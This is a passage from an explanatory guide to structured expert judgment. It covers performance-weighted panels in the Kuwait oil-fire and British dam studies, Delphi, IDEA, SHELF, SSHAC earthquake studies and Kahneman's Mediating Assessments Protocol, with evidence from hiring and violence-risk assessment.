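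The soil panel did badly with either kind of weighting. Cooke and Goossens re-examined its questions and answers, found no satisfactory explanation and blamed the small number of experts and bad luck. Luck alone does not convincingly explain a score of 0.0001, unless many of the 31 questions depended on the same soil properties and so were not independent.

The project itself used equal weights. Cooke and Goossens describe its aim as "political consensus", in which the organisers invite equal numbers of experts from different interest groups and give them equal influence. Equal weighting may make the result easier for both sponsors to accept, but the pooled distributions it produced for settling in dry weather and in rain fitted the seed answers very badly.

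The panels' distributions were inputs for the two computer programs. An analyst draws a random value for each input from the experts' distribution, runs the program and records the predicted deaths, evacuations and other consequences. Repeating this many times gives a range for each consequence. The results could help a regulator see which uncertainties matter most, but they don't determine how much risk is acceptable. Most of the target answers can't be checked without a real accident.

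### Britain's old dams

For the British dam study, the environment department wanted an affordable way to detect internal erosion early. It hired the engineering firm KBR, which asked the panel 11 seed questions and 63 target questions. The target questions covered how common leaks were, how small a leak an inspector could notice, how quickly erosion progressed and which features of a dam sped it up. The experts had to answer in the room so that they couldn't look up the answers to the seed questions.

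At the first workshop, the answers to some questions fell into separate high and low groups. The organisers held a second workshop with a longer technical discussion and added two academics. Brown and Aspinall report that this split had mostly disappeared by the end. An expert with outlying answers also revised them after the second workshop. By the second workshop, the organisers had preliminary results from a separate industry survey, so the second round may not have been fully independent of that survey.

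In the first round, every expert kept some weight, and the study's owners capped the highest weight at 100 times the lowest to avoid extreme differences. For the second round, they required at least six of the 11 experts to keep some weight. The analysts raised the cut-off as far as this rule allowed, which left five experts with no weight. Among the other six, the highest weight was about nine times the lowest. The change had only a modest effect on most results, although for one question the pooled median was 987 under one weighting and 1,470 under the other. Both medians had ranges extending beyond 20,000.

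The experts had also rated each other at the first workshop. Some highly regarded experts did much worse on the seed questions than their colleagues might have expected, while others did much better. Brown and Aspinall suggest that people who seem hesitant may be better at recognising what they don't know.

Combining experts had a much clearer benefit than weighting them. In Cooke and Goossens's analysis, the best single expert had a statistical accuracy of only 0.011, while the equally weighted pool scored 0.49 and the performance-weighted pool scored 0.62. The experts' narrow ranges covered different values, so the pooled ranges contained many more of the true answers.

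Some of the panel's answers could be checked indirectly. Its estimates of leakage agreed reasonably well with calculations of how much water would flow through cracks of different widths. The speed of erosion was harder to check. The industry survey went to 117 people, 19 of whom described 34 serious incidents. Their estimates of how long the dams would have taken to fail were much longer than the panel's (see the first section). Brown and Aspinall call the two sets of results "broadly consistent", which is hard to accept for the time to failure.

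The people surveyed were also guessing, because someone had intervened in time and nobody saw how long the dam would have lasted. Incidents that engineers catch in time may also develop more slowly than average. The survey is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the panel's warning that some dams could fail within a day. The panel's results went into a model of internal erosion and were intended to inform guidance on inspections. An official deciding how often to inspect can use them to see what a monthly visit might miss, but not to calculate the number of failures reliably.

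### Deaths from the Kuwait oil fires

After the Gulf War, Kuwait sought compensation from Iraq for deaths caused by smoke from burning oil wells between February and October 1991. Researchers at Harvard used the classical model to estimate how much breathing fine particles increases the risk of death. They consulted six experts, who gave five quantiles for each answer instead of the usual three, according to TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Health impact of the 1991 Kuwait oil fires*. Kuwait combined estimates of people's exposure to the smoke with estimates of its effect on mortality.

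The experts' best estimates of the death toll were 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874. Aspinall reports that equal weighting gave 82 deaths, with a 90% range from 18 to 400, and performance weighting gave 35, with a range from 16 to 54. Kuwait claimed $5.5 million for each of 35 deaths, or $192.5 million in total. At the same amount per death, the equal-weight estimate would have made the claim $451 million, which is over $250 million more.

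The panel's 12 seed questions don't clearly show which estimate was better. Cooke and Goossens give the equally weighted pool a statistical accuracy of 0.65 and the performance-weighted pool 0.58, a difference too small to mean much. The performance-weighted pool was more informative, but that doesn't show that the upper limit should have fallen from 400 deaths to 54. Kuwait's claim gave a wider range, from 0 to 116.

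The claim failed for a different reason. In the United Nations Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations* (2005), the commissioners accepted that the smoke could have been enough to increase mortality, but found that Kuwait had not shown that 35 people had actually died early or that the invasion had directly caused any such deaths. They recommended no compensation. Iraq had objected that a model was not concrete evidence of a loss, and Kuwait had already acknowledged that it couldn't identify the victims, because a death caused by smoke looks the same as one from other causes.

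Aspinall describes this decision as a rejection of expert elicitation as evidence. The commissioners' stated reason was narrower. They said Kuwait had provided no information about actual deaths. They were willing to use statistical estimates elsewhere in the same case. Kuwait had claimed, based partly on a survey of its population, that the invasion caused 90,387 cases of post-traumatic stress disorder. The commissioners, who also had evidence of treatment, reduced this to about 41,700 cases and recommended $5.9 million for treatment. Better weights wouldn't have supplied the missing evidence of deaths from the smoke. Anyone planning to use a panel in a legal dispute needs to find out first what kind of proof the tribunal will accept.

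### Testing forecasts of rare events

A high success rate can be misleading when most of the feared events don't happen. Suppose a panel considers 100 scenarios that each have a 5% chance, and the baseline forecast is always 5%. Someone who always answers 0% will beat the baseline in about 95 cases, a higher success rate than the Montserrat committee's. But their Brier score will be about 0.05, worse than the baseline's 0.0475, so their overall skill will be negative. The average skill across all 110 Montserrat forecasts, with separate results for the events that happened, would therefore be better evidence than the number of successes.

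Even an average over many forecasts hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0001 to the total of squared errors and a forecast of 0.1% adds 0.000001. Ordinary errors in other forecasts will easily hide that difference, although the first forecast implies ten times as many expected deaths. One disaster would be informative, but it wouldn't show exactly what the probability had been. The explosion on Montserrat in 1996 doesn't prove that the earlier estimate of 10% was wrong, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

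Panels can be tested much better when outcomes are frequent. Cooke and Goossens describe a Dutch investment firm that asked five of its staff to forecast office rents. The seed questions were 16 published rent figures for large cities, and the target questions were the rents of 15 of the firm's own properties, which became known a year later. On the 16 seed questions, statistical accuracy was 0.33 with performance weights and 0.06 with equal weights. On all 31 questions, it was 0.82 and 0.005, respectively. This was only one small panel, and rents in the same market tend to move together, but the firm could compare the panel's answers with the figures it cared about.

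A panel assessing disaster risks can do something similar for the more common steps that lead to a disaster. For a new dome collapse to kill people on Montserrat during a pause in the eruption, lava generally has to return, the growing dome has to collapse and the flow has to reach an occupied area. Lava returned several times, so outsiders could score the committee's forecasts of that step. Very large flows towards the populated north were too rare for outsiders to score forecasts of them. An official deciding where to put the boundary would then know that the committee's forecasts of new lava had a track record, but that its estimates of how far the largest flows could reach still depended on models and the experts' judgment.

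## Running a Delphi panel or a moderated discussion

Delphi panels and moderated discussions let experts change their answers after learning what the others think and why, whereas a weighted panel keeps the original answers and changes how much each one counts. The exchange can correct an expert's misreading of the question or spread a fact that only one person knew, but it can also lead experts to agree mainly because they want to fit in.

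### The Delphi rounds

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features of a Delphi exercise: anonymous answers, controlled feedback and a statistical group answer. Anonymity reduces the influence of senior or talkative people. Controlled feedback means the experts see only a summary of each other's answers and reasons, without the irrelevant talk of a meeting. The group's answer is a statistic such as the median, so the panel can finish without anyone having to give in.

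Olaf Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, who usually signed himself Helmer and developed the method with Dalkey, describes a version with four questionnaires. A typical exercise of this kind runs as follows:

1. Everyone answers privately. The organisers put the answers in order and find the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half. With 11 answers, the median is the sixth and the quartiles are the third and the ninth.
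2. Each expert sees these three figures and may revise. The organisers ask anyone who is still outside the middle half to explain why.
3. The organisers circulate the explanations without names, along with the new median and quartiles. Experts revise again and can write counterarguments.
4. The experts see the counterarguments and give their final answers.

When a Delphi panel requires written reasons only from people with unusual answers, changing an answer is less work than defending it. Someone who guessed and landed in the middle doesn't have to explain anything. Organisers can avoid giving people this incentive to conform by asking everyone for reasons in the first round.

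They also need a stopping rule. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* lists three: stopping when the answers are stable, when the panel agrees, or after a set number of rounds. Waiting for agreement is a poor rule for estimates, because the organisers keep asking until the dissenters give in or drop out. A set number is easiest to defend, since nobody can add a round to get a neater result. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that the spread of answers usually narrows with every round, but accuracy doesn't necessarily improve. In a later four-round experiment with ten graduate students, Dalkey found that accuracy peaked in the second round and then fell. The experiment was small, but it gives no reason to go beyond two or three rounds.

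The final estimate is usually the median of the last answers. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, and one wild guess hardly moves it. If the experts have given ranges, the analyst can average their distributions instead, as in a weighted panel. Dalkey tried a rough version of this with two groups of students and took the most likely value of the combined distribution. On 20 questions, that value was closer to the truth than the median of the students' best guesses 12 times in one group and 7 times in the other, so the test didn't show which method is more accurate.

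### Testing Delphi on known answers

The first Delphi study asked seven experts how many atomic bombs of the Hiroshima type the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. RAND finished it in 1951, but it stayed secret for about ten years, until Dalkey and Helmer described it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). The panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a factor of 100, and their last from 167 to 360, a factor of about two. The study shows that Delphi can bring experts' answers closer together, but because the right number is unknown, it doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

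In 1968 Dalkey's team began testing the method on almanac questions with known answers, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. They paid university students to take part, who didn't know the answers but could reason towards an estimate. The students' first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The team then showed them the median and quartiles of their answers and asked again.

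Students may behave differently when nobody yet knows the answer. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) therefore asked 151 students in eight groups to forecast economic, political and population figures up to six months ahead. The table shows how often a group's median became more or less accurate in these experiments and in a smaller one that added a discussion.

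| What happened between the two answers | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac questions: students saw the median and quartiles | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Forecasts: students saw the median and quartiles | 45 | 69 | 14 |
| Discussion experiment: 23 students saw the median and quartiles | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Discussion experiment: the same students then talked in twos and threes | 9 | 3 | 8 |

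Feedback helped more often than it hurt, but the gains were small. In the forecasting groups that gave single figures, the median forecast was typically wrong by a factor of 2.7 before feedback and 2.6 after.

The evidence against ordinary meetings is weaker than Delphi's reputation suggests. Dalkey split ten graduate students into two groups of five and had them answer half of 20 questions by questionnaire and half in a meeting with a set agenda. The questionnaires gave the better answer on 13 questions and the meetings on 7. If the two methods were equally good, the questionnaires would still win at least 13 of 20 questions about 13% of the time by chance.

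Dalkey also describes an experiment by Campbell in which groups of graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups free to work however they liked were more accurate on two. Afterwards, all the groups met to discuss some of the indices. The discussion made the Delphi groups' answers worse in seven of nine cases but improved the other groups' answers in six of nine. One possible reason is that the Delphi groups had already used most of what they knew.

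The psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the controlled experiments in 1999. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, worse in two and about equally well in two. They did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one and about equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures. Most of the studies used students, so the results are encouraging for a sponsor with a panel of specialists, but the sponsor can't assume the effect will be the same size.

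### Why agreement grows faster than accuracy

Dalkey called people who kept their first answer "holdouts" and people who changed it "swingers". The holdouts' first answers were closer to the truth on average. If the swingers move towards the group's average, that average moves towards the holdouts and usually becomes more accurate.

Suppose five engineers estimate how many leaks inspectors will report at a region's dams next year, and the true number turns out to be 120. After the first round, they learn that their median estimate is 200. The last three columns show different ways the second round could go.

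| Engineer | First answer | Everyone moves halfway to the median | Ana and Ben stay put | Carl also accepts Ana's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Ben | 180 | 190 | 180 | 180 |
| Carl | 200 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Dora | 220 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Ed | 300 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| **Median** | 200 | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| **Average** | 200 | 200 | 188 | 178 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | 200 | 100 | 150 | 150 |

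When everyone moves halfway to the median, the spread halves, but the median and the average are still 80 too high. Ana, who was nearly right, is now further from the truth. Someone who saw only the second round would think the panel had become more certain for a good reason.

When Ana and Ben keep their answers because they know more, the average improves by 12. The median doesn't change, because the others drift towards it without crossing it. In the last column, Carl reads Ana's explanation that many of the dams have had repairs and lowers his answer to 150, so the median falls to 180.

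This improvement depends on the more accurate panelists moving less than the others. If Ed had stayed at 300 while the others moved halfway, the average would have risen to 210. Dalkey found that how far people moved depended mainly on their distance from the median and much less on their distance from the truth. The holdouts also tended to start near the median, so some may have stayed put because the feedback gave them no reason to move, rather than because they knew more.

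Dalkey and Brown measured the effect by dividing each question's error by the spread of the answers. This ratio rose between rounds on 29 of the 32 forecasting questions they could check, typically by a factor of 1.8. If the error falls by 4%, as it did in the groups that gave single figures, that rise means the spread fell by almost half. They called this "overconvergence". A sponsor who wants to know how uncertain a panel is should look at the spread of the first answers, because the spread of the last answers will usually make the panel look more certain than its accuracy justifies.

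Dalkey found no benefit from sharing reasons in a test with almanac questions, although we would expect sharing to help, as it did with Carl. A group that read summaries of each other's reasons improved no more than a group that saw only the figures. The participants were students, who had little to teach each other about topics such as telephones in Africa, so the result is weaker evidence about specialists who have worked with different data.

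Dalkey also suggested telling each person only where their answer stands in the group, to weaken the pull of the median. Ana would learn that her answer was the lowest of the five, but not that the median was 200. She would have a reason to check her work but no number to copy.

### Objections to Delphi

By the early 1970s hundreds of Delphi studies were in print, but few people had examined the method critically. RAND commissioned a review from Sackman (1974), one of its researchers. His report, *Delphi Assessment*, covered about 150 studies and publications and recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it. He published the critique as a book the following year.

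Many of his complaints were about how the panels were run. Organisers chose "experts" without a clear standard, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgments on complicated subjects. They then presented the collected opinions as systematic predictions. He also thought the feedback produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

Defenders of Delphi replied to Sackman in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were bad but argued that their faults didn't discredit the method. Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi is meant to help people deliberate when there are no data, not to produce scientific findings.

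Goldschmidt has a point, since Sackman wrote that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven" and hadn't compared Delphi with other forecasting methods. Coates's defence works for panels that explore a problem or weigh priorities, but not for a panel that offers a number for use in a decision. Sackman's preferred alternative, professionally designed questionnaires, doesn't solve that problem, because they measure people's beliefs more reliably but those beliefs can still be wrong. His strongest demand was that organisers link Delphi questions to independently checkable answers, which a panel can do by including seed questions.

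Checks on real Delphi forecasts are hard to find. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes one, in which researchers went back to the people who had contributed to a 1969 forecast. The predictions had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors were disillusioned with the project. Other methods might have done no better over those eight years, but the case shows that a panel's forecast can reflect shared hopes as well as shared knowledge.

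### IDEA and the Sheffield method

Delphi is a slow way to clear up a misunderstanding. If Dora has counted every damp patch and Ana only flowing water, they may need a whole round of questionnaires to discover the difference, when a conversation would take a minute. Two protocols are designed to keep this advantage of meetings while limiting the pressure to agree.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first study the question and write down private estimates. A facilitator then shows them all the estimates, usually without names, and leads a discussion about why they differ. The aim is to compare evidence and make sure everyone is answering the same question, not to reach agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate. An analyst combines the second estimates with a formula, using either equal weights or weights based on how well each expert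 answered seed questions.

With the five engineers, the facilitator might ask what could make the number as low as 100 and let anyone answer. Ana can explain her reasoning without saying the estimate was hers. Dora can correct her figure in private afterwards, which is easier than admitting a mistake in front of colleagues.

The discussion experiment in the table followed almost this order: private estimates, feedback, discussion in small groups and private estimates again. The discussion improved nine medians and made eight worse. The students had no documents to study and little special knowledge to share, so this isn't a fair test of IDEA. But it shows that collecting private answers before and after a discussion isn't enough to make the discussion useful.

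The **Sheffield method**, or SHELF, also begins with private estimates and a discussion, but the group then has to agree on a single distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing everything the experts have said. Ed can keep his own estimate of 300 leaks and still agree that such an observer would think 160 more likely and give 300 only a small probability.

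This question gives the experts a common task when they can't agree on the answer itself. It also gives the facilitator a lot of influence. A confident speaker can claim to know what the impartial observer would think, and no formula links the private estimates to the result, so an outsider can't recalculate it. Hanea and colleagues note that later versions average the experts' views if the group can't agree. This safeguard is useful as long as the organisers announce it beforehand. Otherwise people may feel that disagreement would make the meeting a failure.

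Hanea and colleagues, two of whom helped develop IDEA, knew of no experiment large enough to show which of IDEA, the Sheffield method and the classical model gives the best estimates. They also knew of no study of how facilitators influence these groups. A sponsor can therefore choose between IDEA and the Sheffield method on practical grounds. IDEA is easier to audit because the private estimates and the formula are on record. The Sheffield method suits a sponsor who needs one distribution that the whole group will explain and defend.

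### The SSHAC process for earthquake hazards

In the 1980s two large studies estimated the earthquake danger at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States and came to very different results, although their experts worked from much the same data. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry's research institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) summarises the committee's conclusion that such differences usually come from how organisers use their experts rather than from the science. Experts had met too little, nobody was clearly responsible for the combined result, and sponsors had fixed the formula for combining judgments in advance.

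The committee distinguished four meanings of consensus. Experts may all believe in the same value, or in the same probability distribution. They may instead agree only that a combined distribution fairly represents the panel, or that it fairly represents the whole scientific community. The committee aimed for the last of these, which it thought might be the easiest to reach.

Suppose one expert thinks a site has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of shaking hard enough to damage a plant, another thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000, and neither can persuade the other. They may still agree that informed scientists are evenly divided between the two views and that a fair summary gives each view half the weight. The combined chance is then 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00055, or about 1 in 1,800. Both experts can sign a report that gives this figure as a summary of scientific opinion, even though neither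 believes it is the true chance.

Studies come in four levels. At Level 1, a small team reviews the literature and data and builds the model. At Level 2, the team also consults outside specialists. At Level 3, it brings them together in workshops. At Level 4, a panel of experts makes separate evaluations, and a "technical facilitator/integrator" leads their discussions and combines the results. The facilitator/integrator is usually a group of two or three people who between them know earthquakes, hazard calculations and elicitation.

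Everyone has a defined role. Resource experts present data, and proponents argue for a particular model. Evaluators consider all the models, including their own, and explain how much support each deserves. The facilitator may ask listeners to explain a colleague's argument back to that colleague, to make sure they understand it before they reject it. Independent reviewers follow the work from the beginning and write a closing letter.

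The committee also had to decide how to treat outliers. An expert in an earlier study had been certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale would occur throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this prediction a probability of at least 20%. Budnitz and colleagues would ask the panel how many scientists outside the room share the view. If one in a hundred do, the integrator can give the view a weight of 1%, so it adds only one percentage point to the probability.

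This avoids letting the choice of five panellists determine the result, but it can also let the majority outvote someone who is right. The committee defines an outlier as someone whose view both differs greatly from the others and lacks support that the others find convincing, so the majority judges the minority's evidence. In the classical model, the same expert could earn weight by doing well on seed questions, whatever colleagues thought.

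A National Research Council panel reviewed the committee's report. It liked the role of the facilitator/integrator but doubted that experts can judge what the whole informed community thinks on every relevant issue. It found some of the recommended statistics more sophisticated than the data justified, and suggested that combining views by judgment may be at least as valid as using a formula. It also complained that the committee hadn't documented in detail how it drew its lessons from earlier studies. The full procedure is expensive, and the panel expected organisations to use it almost exclusively for major critical facilities.

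NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) now sets the goal of capturing the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", which are the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and its limits. The earlier goal was to represent the community's opinions. An interpretation must now be technically defensible, however many people hold it. All the recent studies the guidelines list are Level 3, and US nuclear plants also used Level 3 studies when they reassessed their earthquake hazards after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

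A typical Level 3 study has three workshops. The first covers the important issues and data, the second covers competing models, and the third covers the effects of the team's draft model. In the third, the team learns which disagreements matter. If choosing one theory about a fault over another hardly changes the estimated danger at the site, the team can stop arguing about which is right.

Studies also become outdated. The guidelines recommend starting any review with a new Level 1 study and comparing its results with those of the existing study. Depending on the differences, the sponsor can keep the old study, revise part of it or replace it. This is much cheaper than repeating the workshops every time someone publishes a new model.

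The NRC admits that "there is no quantitative test" of whether a study has captured the right range. It relies on a faithfully followed process and the reviewers' approval. SSHAC studies therefore lack the kind of track record that weighted panels have built on seed questions. A regulator can check that the team considered the relevant models and explained its choices, but not whether damaging shaking really has a 1 in 1,800 chance each year.

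### Telling real agreement from conformity

The four procedures deal with group pressure in different ways:

| Procedure | Dominant voices | Errors that everyone shares | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answers are anonymous | Written reasons may reveal them, but feedback pulls people towards a wrong median | The median can hide a minority unless organisers publish the spread and the reasons |
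| IDEA | Experts answer privately before and after the discussion | Questions from colleagues may reveal them | Every final estimate enters the pooled distribution |
| Sheffield method | Private first estimates help, then the facilitator has to restrain people | Experts imagine an observer without their field's loyalties | A minority view survives only if the group includes it in the agreed distribution |
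| SSHAC | Proponents argue their case but evaluators decide | Outside proponents and independent reviewers look for gaps | Defensible minority views get some weight |

None of these methods can reliably correct a mistake that everyone involved makes. The XMRV panel would still have estimated the prevalence of a laboratory contaminant if its members had answered anonymously for four rounds.

Agreement is most informative when it exists before the experts see one another's answers. In Dalkey and Brown's experiment, groups whose first answers were closer together tended to make smaller errors. The correlation between the spread of first answers and the group's error was 0.63 for forecasts, compared with 0.39 for almanac questions in earlier tests. However, experts may agree even at this stage because they all relied on the same source.

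Agreement that appears later is a genuine result if the experts can name what changed their minds, such as a measurement they hadn't seen or a definition they had misread. If they moved towards the median and can give no reason except that others disagreed, the procedure has probably produced the agreement. Organisers can separate the two causes by first circulating the reasons without figures and collecting new answers, then showing the median and collecting answers again. The reasons can explain the first change, but much of the second may be conformity.

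Such a record would have helped explain why the British dam panel's high and low groups had mostly merged by the end of the second workshop. Each expert's reasons for revising their figures would have shown how much the discussion, the two new members and the early survey results each mattered.

Readers should also check who dropped out. If Ana gets tired of defending her answer and leaves after the first round, the remaining engineers' answers run from 180 to 300. The spread falls from 200 to 120 and the median rises from 200 to 210, although nobody has changed their mind. A report that gives only the final round will make this look like progress towards consensus. The organisers can prevent this by keeping the first answers of everyone who leaves and publishing the results with and without them.

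When a panel evaluates proposals instead of estimating quantities, agreement can be valuable because people are more likely to carry out a decision they accept. The final scores still have to be private, because if members publicly vote for a proposal they privately oppose, the decision has less support than the vote suggests.

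## Scoring dimensions separately before an overall judgment

Private scores protect committee members from pressure to agree, but not from their own first impressions. A director who likes a company's founder may also rate its accounts and its factory too highly. Scoring each dimension separately is meant to prevent this.

### The army interview

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes how he came to this idea as a 21-year-old lieutenant in the Israeli army. He dates the work to 1955, though later accounts he co-wrote give 1956. The overall ratings that had predicted poorly came from young conscripts, most of them women, who talked to each recruit about a range of topics for 15 to 20 minutes.

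Kahneman had read Meehl's book on clinical and statistical prediction, published the year before. For each of six traits he wrote factual questions, such as how many jobs a recruit had held and how often he saw his friends. Interviewers took the traits in a fixed order and scored each from 1 to 5 before going on to the next. Kahneman told them not to think about how the recruit would do as a soldier, because a formula would predict that. One interviewer complained, "You are turning us into robots!" As a compromise, Kahneman let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score from 1 to 5.

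After several hundred interviews, the army collected commanding officers' evaluations of the soldiers. The sum of the six scores predicted these evaluations much better than the old ratings had, though far from perfectly. To Kahneman's surprise, the closing score did just as well as the sum. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that the two together predicted best.

The new interview changed the questions, their order and the scoring all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. It does suggest that an overall impression can be useful when it follows a factual assessment. Kahneman's formula gave half the weight to the interviewer's score for overall impression and half to the sum of the six trait scores, so a recruit who charmed the interviewer was still placed partly on the trait scores.

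### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

In 2019 Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony adapted the interview for business decisions and called the result the Mediating Assessments Protocol. *Noise* (2021), which Kahneman and Sibony wrote with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, illustrates it with Mapco, an imaginary company that is thinking of buying a competitor. The protocol has five steps:

1. A committee lists the dimensions before the analysts start work. The list should be short but have a place for every relevant fact, and each fact should preferably affect only one dimension. Mapco's list has seven dimensions, including the quality of the competitor's managers and the chance that the expected benefits of the merger will materialise.
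2. A different analyst studies each dimension, without discussing it with the others. Each analyst writes a chapter that includes any facts that contradict the score and says how confident the analyst is.
3. The chapter ends with a score for how strongly the evidence on that dimension favours or opposes the deal, leaving aside how much the dimension matters. Where possible, the analyst scores the competitor relative to similar cases.
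4. The board discusses one dimension at a time. Members score it privately, see the spread of scores, talk, and score it again.
5. The chair shows the average score for every dimension. Only now do members discuss the deal as a whole, and then they vote.

Comparing a case with similar ones makes its scores more precise. An analyst judging whether regulators will approve the deal starts with the share of comparable deals they approved. Others can check the claim that a product team is in the second-best fifth of its peer group for product launches, whereas "strong" could mean almost anything. Organisations that make the same kind of decision repeatedly can use their own past cases. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a venture capital firm with a list of dozens of founders it has met. The firm's committee asks whether a new founder's technical skills match those of the best people on the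 list or those in the second-best quarter.

Mapco doesn't have enough analysts to assign a different one to each of the seven dimensions, so one analyst assesses two that are as different as possible and finishes her first report before starting the second. An outside personnel specialist helps assess the competitor's managers, because Mapco's own analysts know the competitor's recent results and would find it hard to ignore them.

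Analysts who find something that could end the deal by itself, such as accounting fraud, raise it before the meeting. The 2019 article also advises committees to start with make-or-break dimensions. For example, the cost of a new technology hardly matters if the technology doesn't work.

### How separate scores limit the halo effect

In the **halo effect**, a general impression influences judgments of specific qualities. In an example from *Noise*, two interviewers heard the same candidate explain that he had left a job over a "strategic disagreement with the CEO". The one who already liked him took this as a sign of integrity, while the other saw inflexibility. People also find meaning where there is none. In an experiment from the same book, students interviewed other students using only yes-or-no questions, and some of the interviewees secretly gave random answers. None of their interviewers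 noticed, and they were as likely to feel they had learned a lot about the person as interviewers who had received truthful answers.

Suppose a water company is considering sensors that detect leaks in old dams. Two assessors, Ruth and Sam, score the system from 1 to 10 on five dimensions. If both start by watching the supplier's demonstration and form an overall impression of 9, that impression pulls all their scores halfway towards 9.

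Under the protocol, they divide the dimensions between them. Ruth watches the demonstration and scores leak detection, then looks into the supplier's customer support. Sam never sees the demonstration. He uses another company's records to score false alarms, then winter performance and ease of use. The halo effect is as strong as before, and each assessor's first score pulls their later scores halfway towards it.

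| Dimension | Score the evidence deserves | Both watch the demonstration | They divide the dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects small leaks | 9 | 9 | 9 (Ruth) |
| Few false alarms | 3 | 6 | 3 (Sam) |
| Works in winter | 5 | 7 | 4 (Sam) |
| Easy to use | 7 | 8 | 5 (Sam) |
| Supplier's support | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 (Ruth) |
| **Average** | 5.6 | 7.3 | 5.5 |

When Ruth and Sam both watch the demonstration, their average is 1.7 points too high. Their agreement looks like confirmation, but the same thing has simply impressed them both. When they divide the work, Ruth is still too kind to the supplier, and Sam is too harsh about winter and ease of use. These errors cancel almost exactly by luck. A more dependable benefit is that the board sees the 3 for false alarms and can ask about it. Under the influence of the demonstration, that score would have been an unremarkable 6.

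When only one assessor scores each dimension, no other assessor checks the score. If each assessor's score typically has a random error of 2 points, the average of two independent scores is typically off by about 2/√2 = 1.4 points. A company with enough staff can assign two people to each dimension and have them work separately. The board members' own scores are only a partial check because the members all read the same chapter.

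### Evidence from job interviews

The evidence for the protocol comes mainly from research into hiring. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores each answer against a fixed scale. *Noise* reports correlations of 0.44 to 0.57 between structured interviews and later job performance. If interview scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, the chance of picking the better of two random candidates is 50% + arcsin(*r*)/180°, where *r* is the correlation. That chance is 65% to 69% for structured interviews and 56% to 61% for unstructured ones.

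These figures may be too high. Employers can measure performance only among the people they hired, so researchers adjust the correlations upwards to allow for the candidates who were not hired. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had often adjusted too much. Their own estimates were 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. By the same formula, a structured interview picks the better candidate 64% of the time and an unstructured one 56% of the time. Structure still has a clear advantage, but an employer who uses it will choose the worse of two candidates about a third of the time.

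Google switched to structured interviews after an audit found "zero relationship" between its interviews and later performance. It cut the number of interviews per candidate, which had sometimes reached 25, to four because further interviews added almost nothing. It also had interviewers submit their scores before talking to each other. Interviewers score candidates on general cognitive ability, leadership, cultural fit and knowledge of the role, using written examples of average, good and great answers. A hiring committee then makes an overall judgment.

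Structured interviews usually differ from unstructured ones in several ways, and researchers disagree about what counts as structured. The correlations therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from scoring dimensions separately and how much from asking everyone the same questions. A board whose analysts already use a standard list of questions might gain less from separate scoring than the hiring figures suggest.

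### Evidence from violence risk

Psychiatrists and psychologists who assess whether someone is likely to become violent use a method much closer to the protocol. In **structured professional judgment**, the assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then judges the overall risk. The best-known tool of this kind, the HCR-20, has 20 factors covering the person's history, present mental state and future circumstances. The assessor uses these to judge the risk as low, moderate or high without a formula, whereas an actuarial tool combines the ratings mathematically. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* notes that both kinds of tool can rank people by how likely they are to be violent.

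For a long time, the evidence that such tools do better than unaided opinion was poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the earlier reviews and found that none had compared the two directly. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a substitute for measuring unaided opinions.

The team then made the missing comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), which covered 31 studies and 45,673 judgments. The tools' total scores predicted violent and other offences significantly better than unstructured judgments. This is good evidence for rating factors separately. But a total score is a sum of the ratings, so the finding doesn't show that an assessor's overall judgment after the ratings is equally good.

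An earlier analysis, Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment*, reports that actuarial tools and structured professional judgment didn't differ significantly in accuracy. This is encouraging for people who want to keep a final judgment, but it doesn't prove that the judgment does no harm. Many researchers add up the ratings in a professional-judgment tool, so a study of the HCR-20 may not test the assessor's conclusion.

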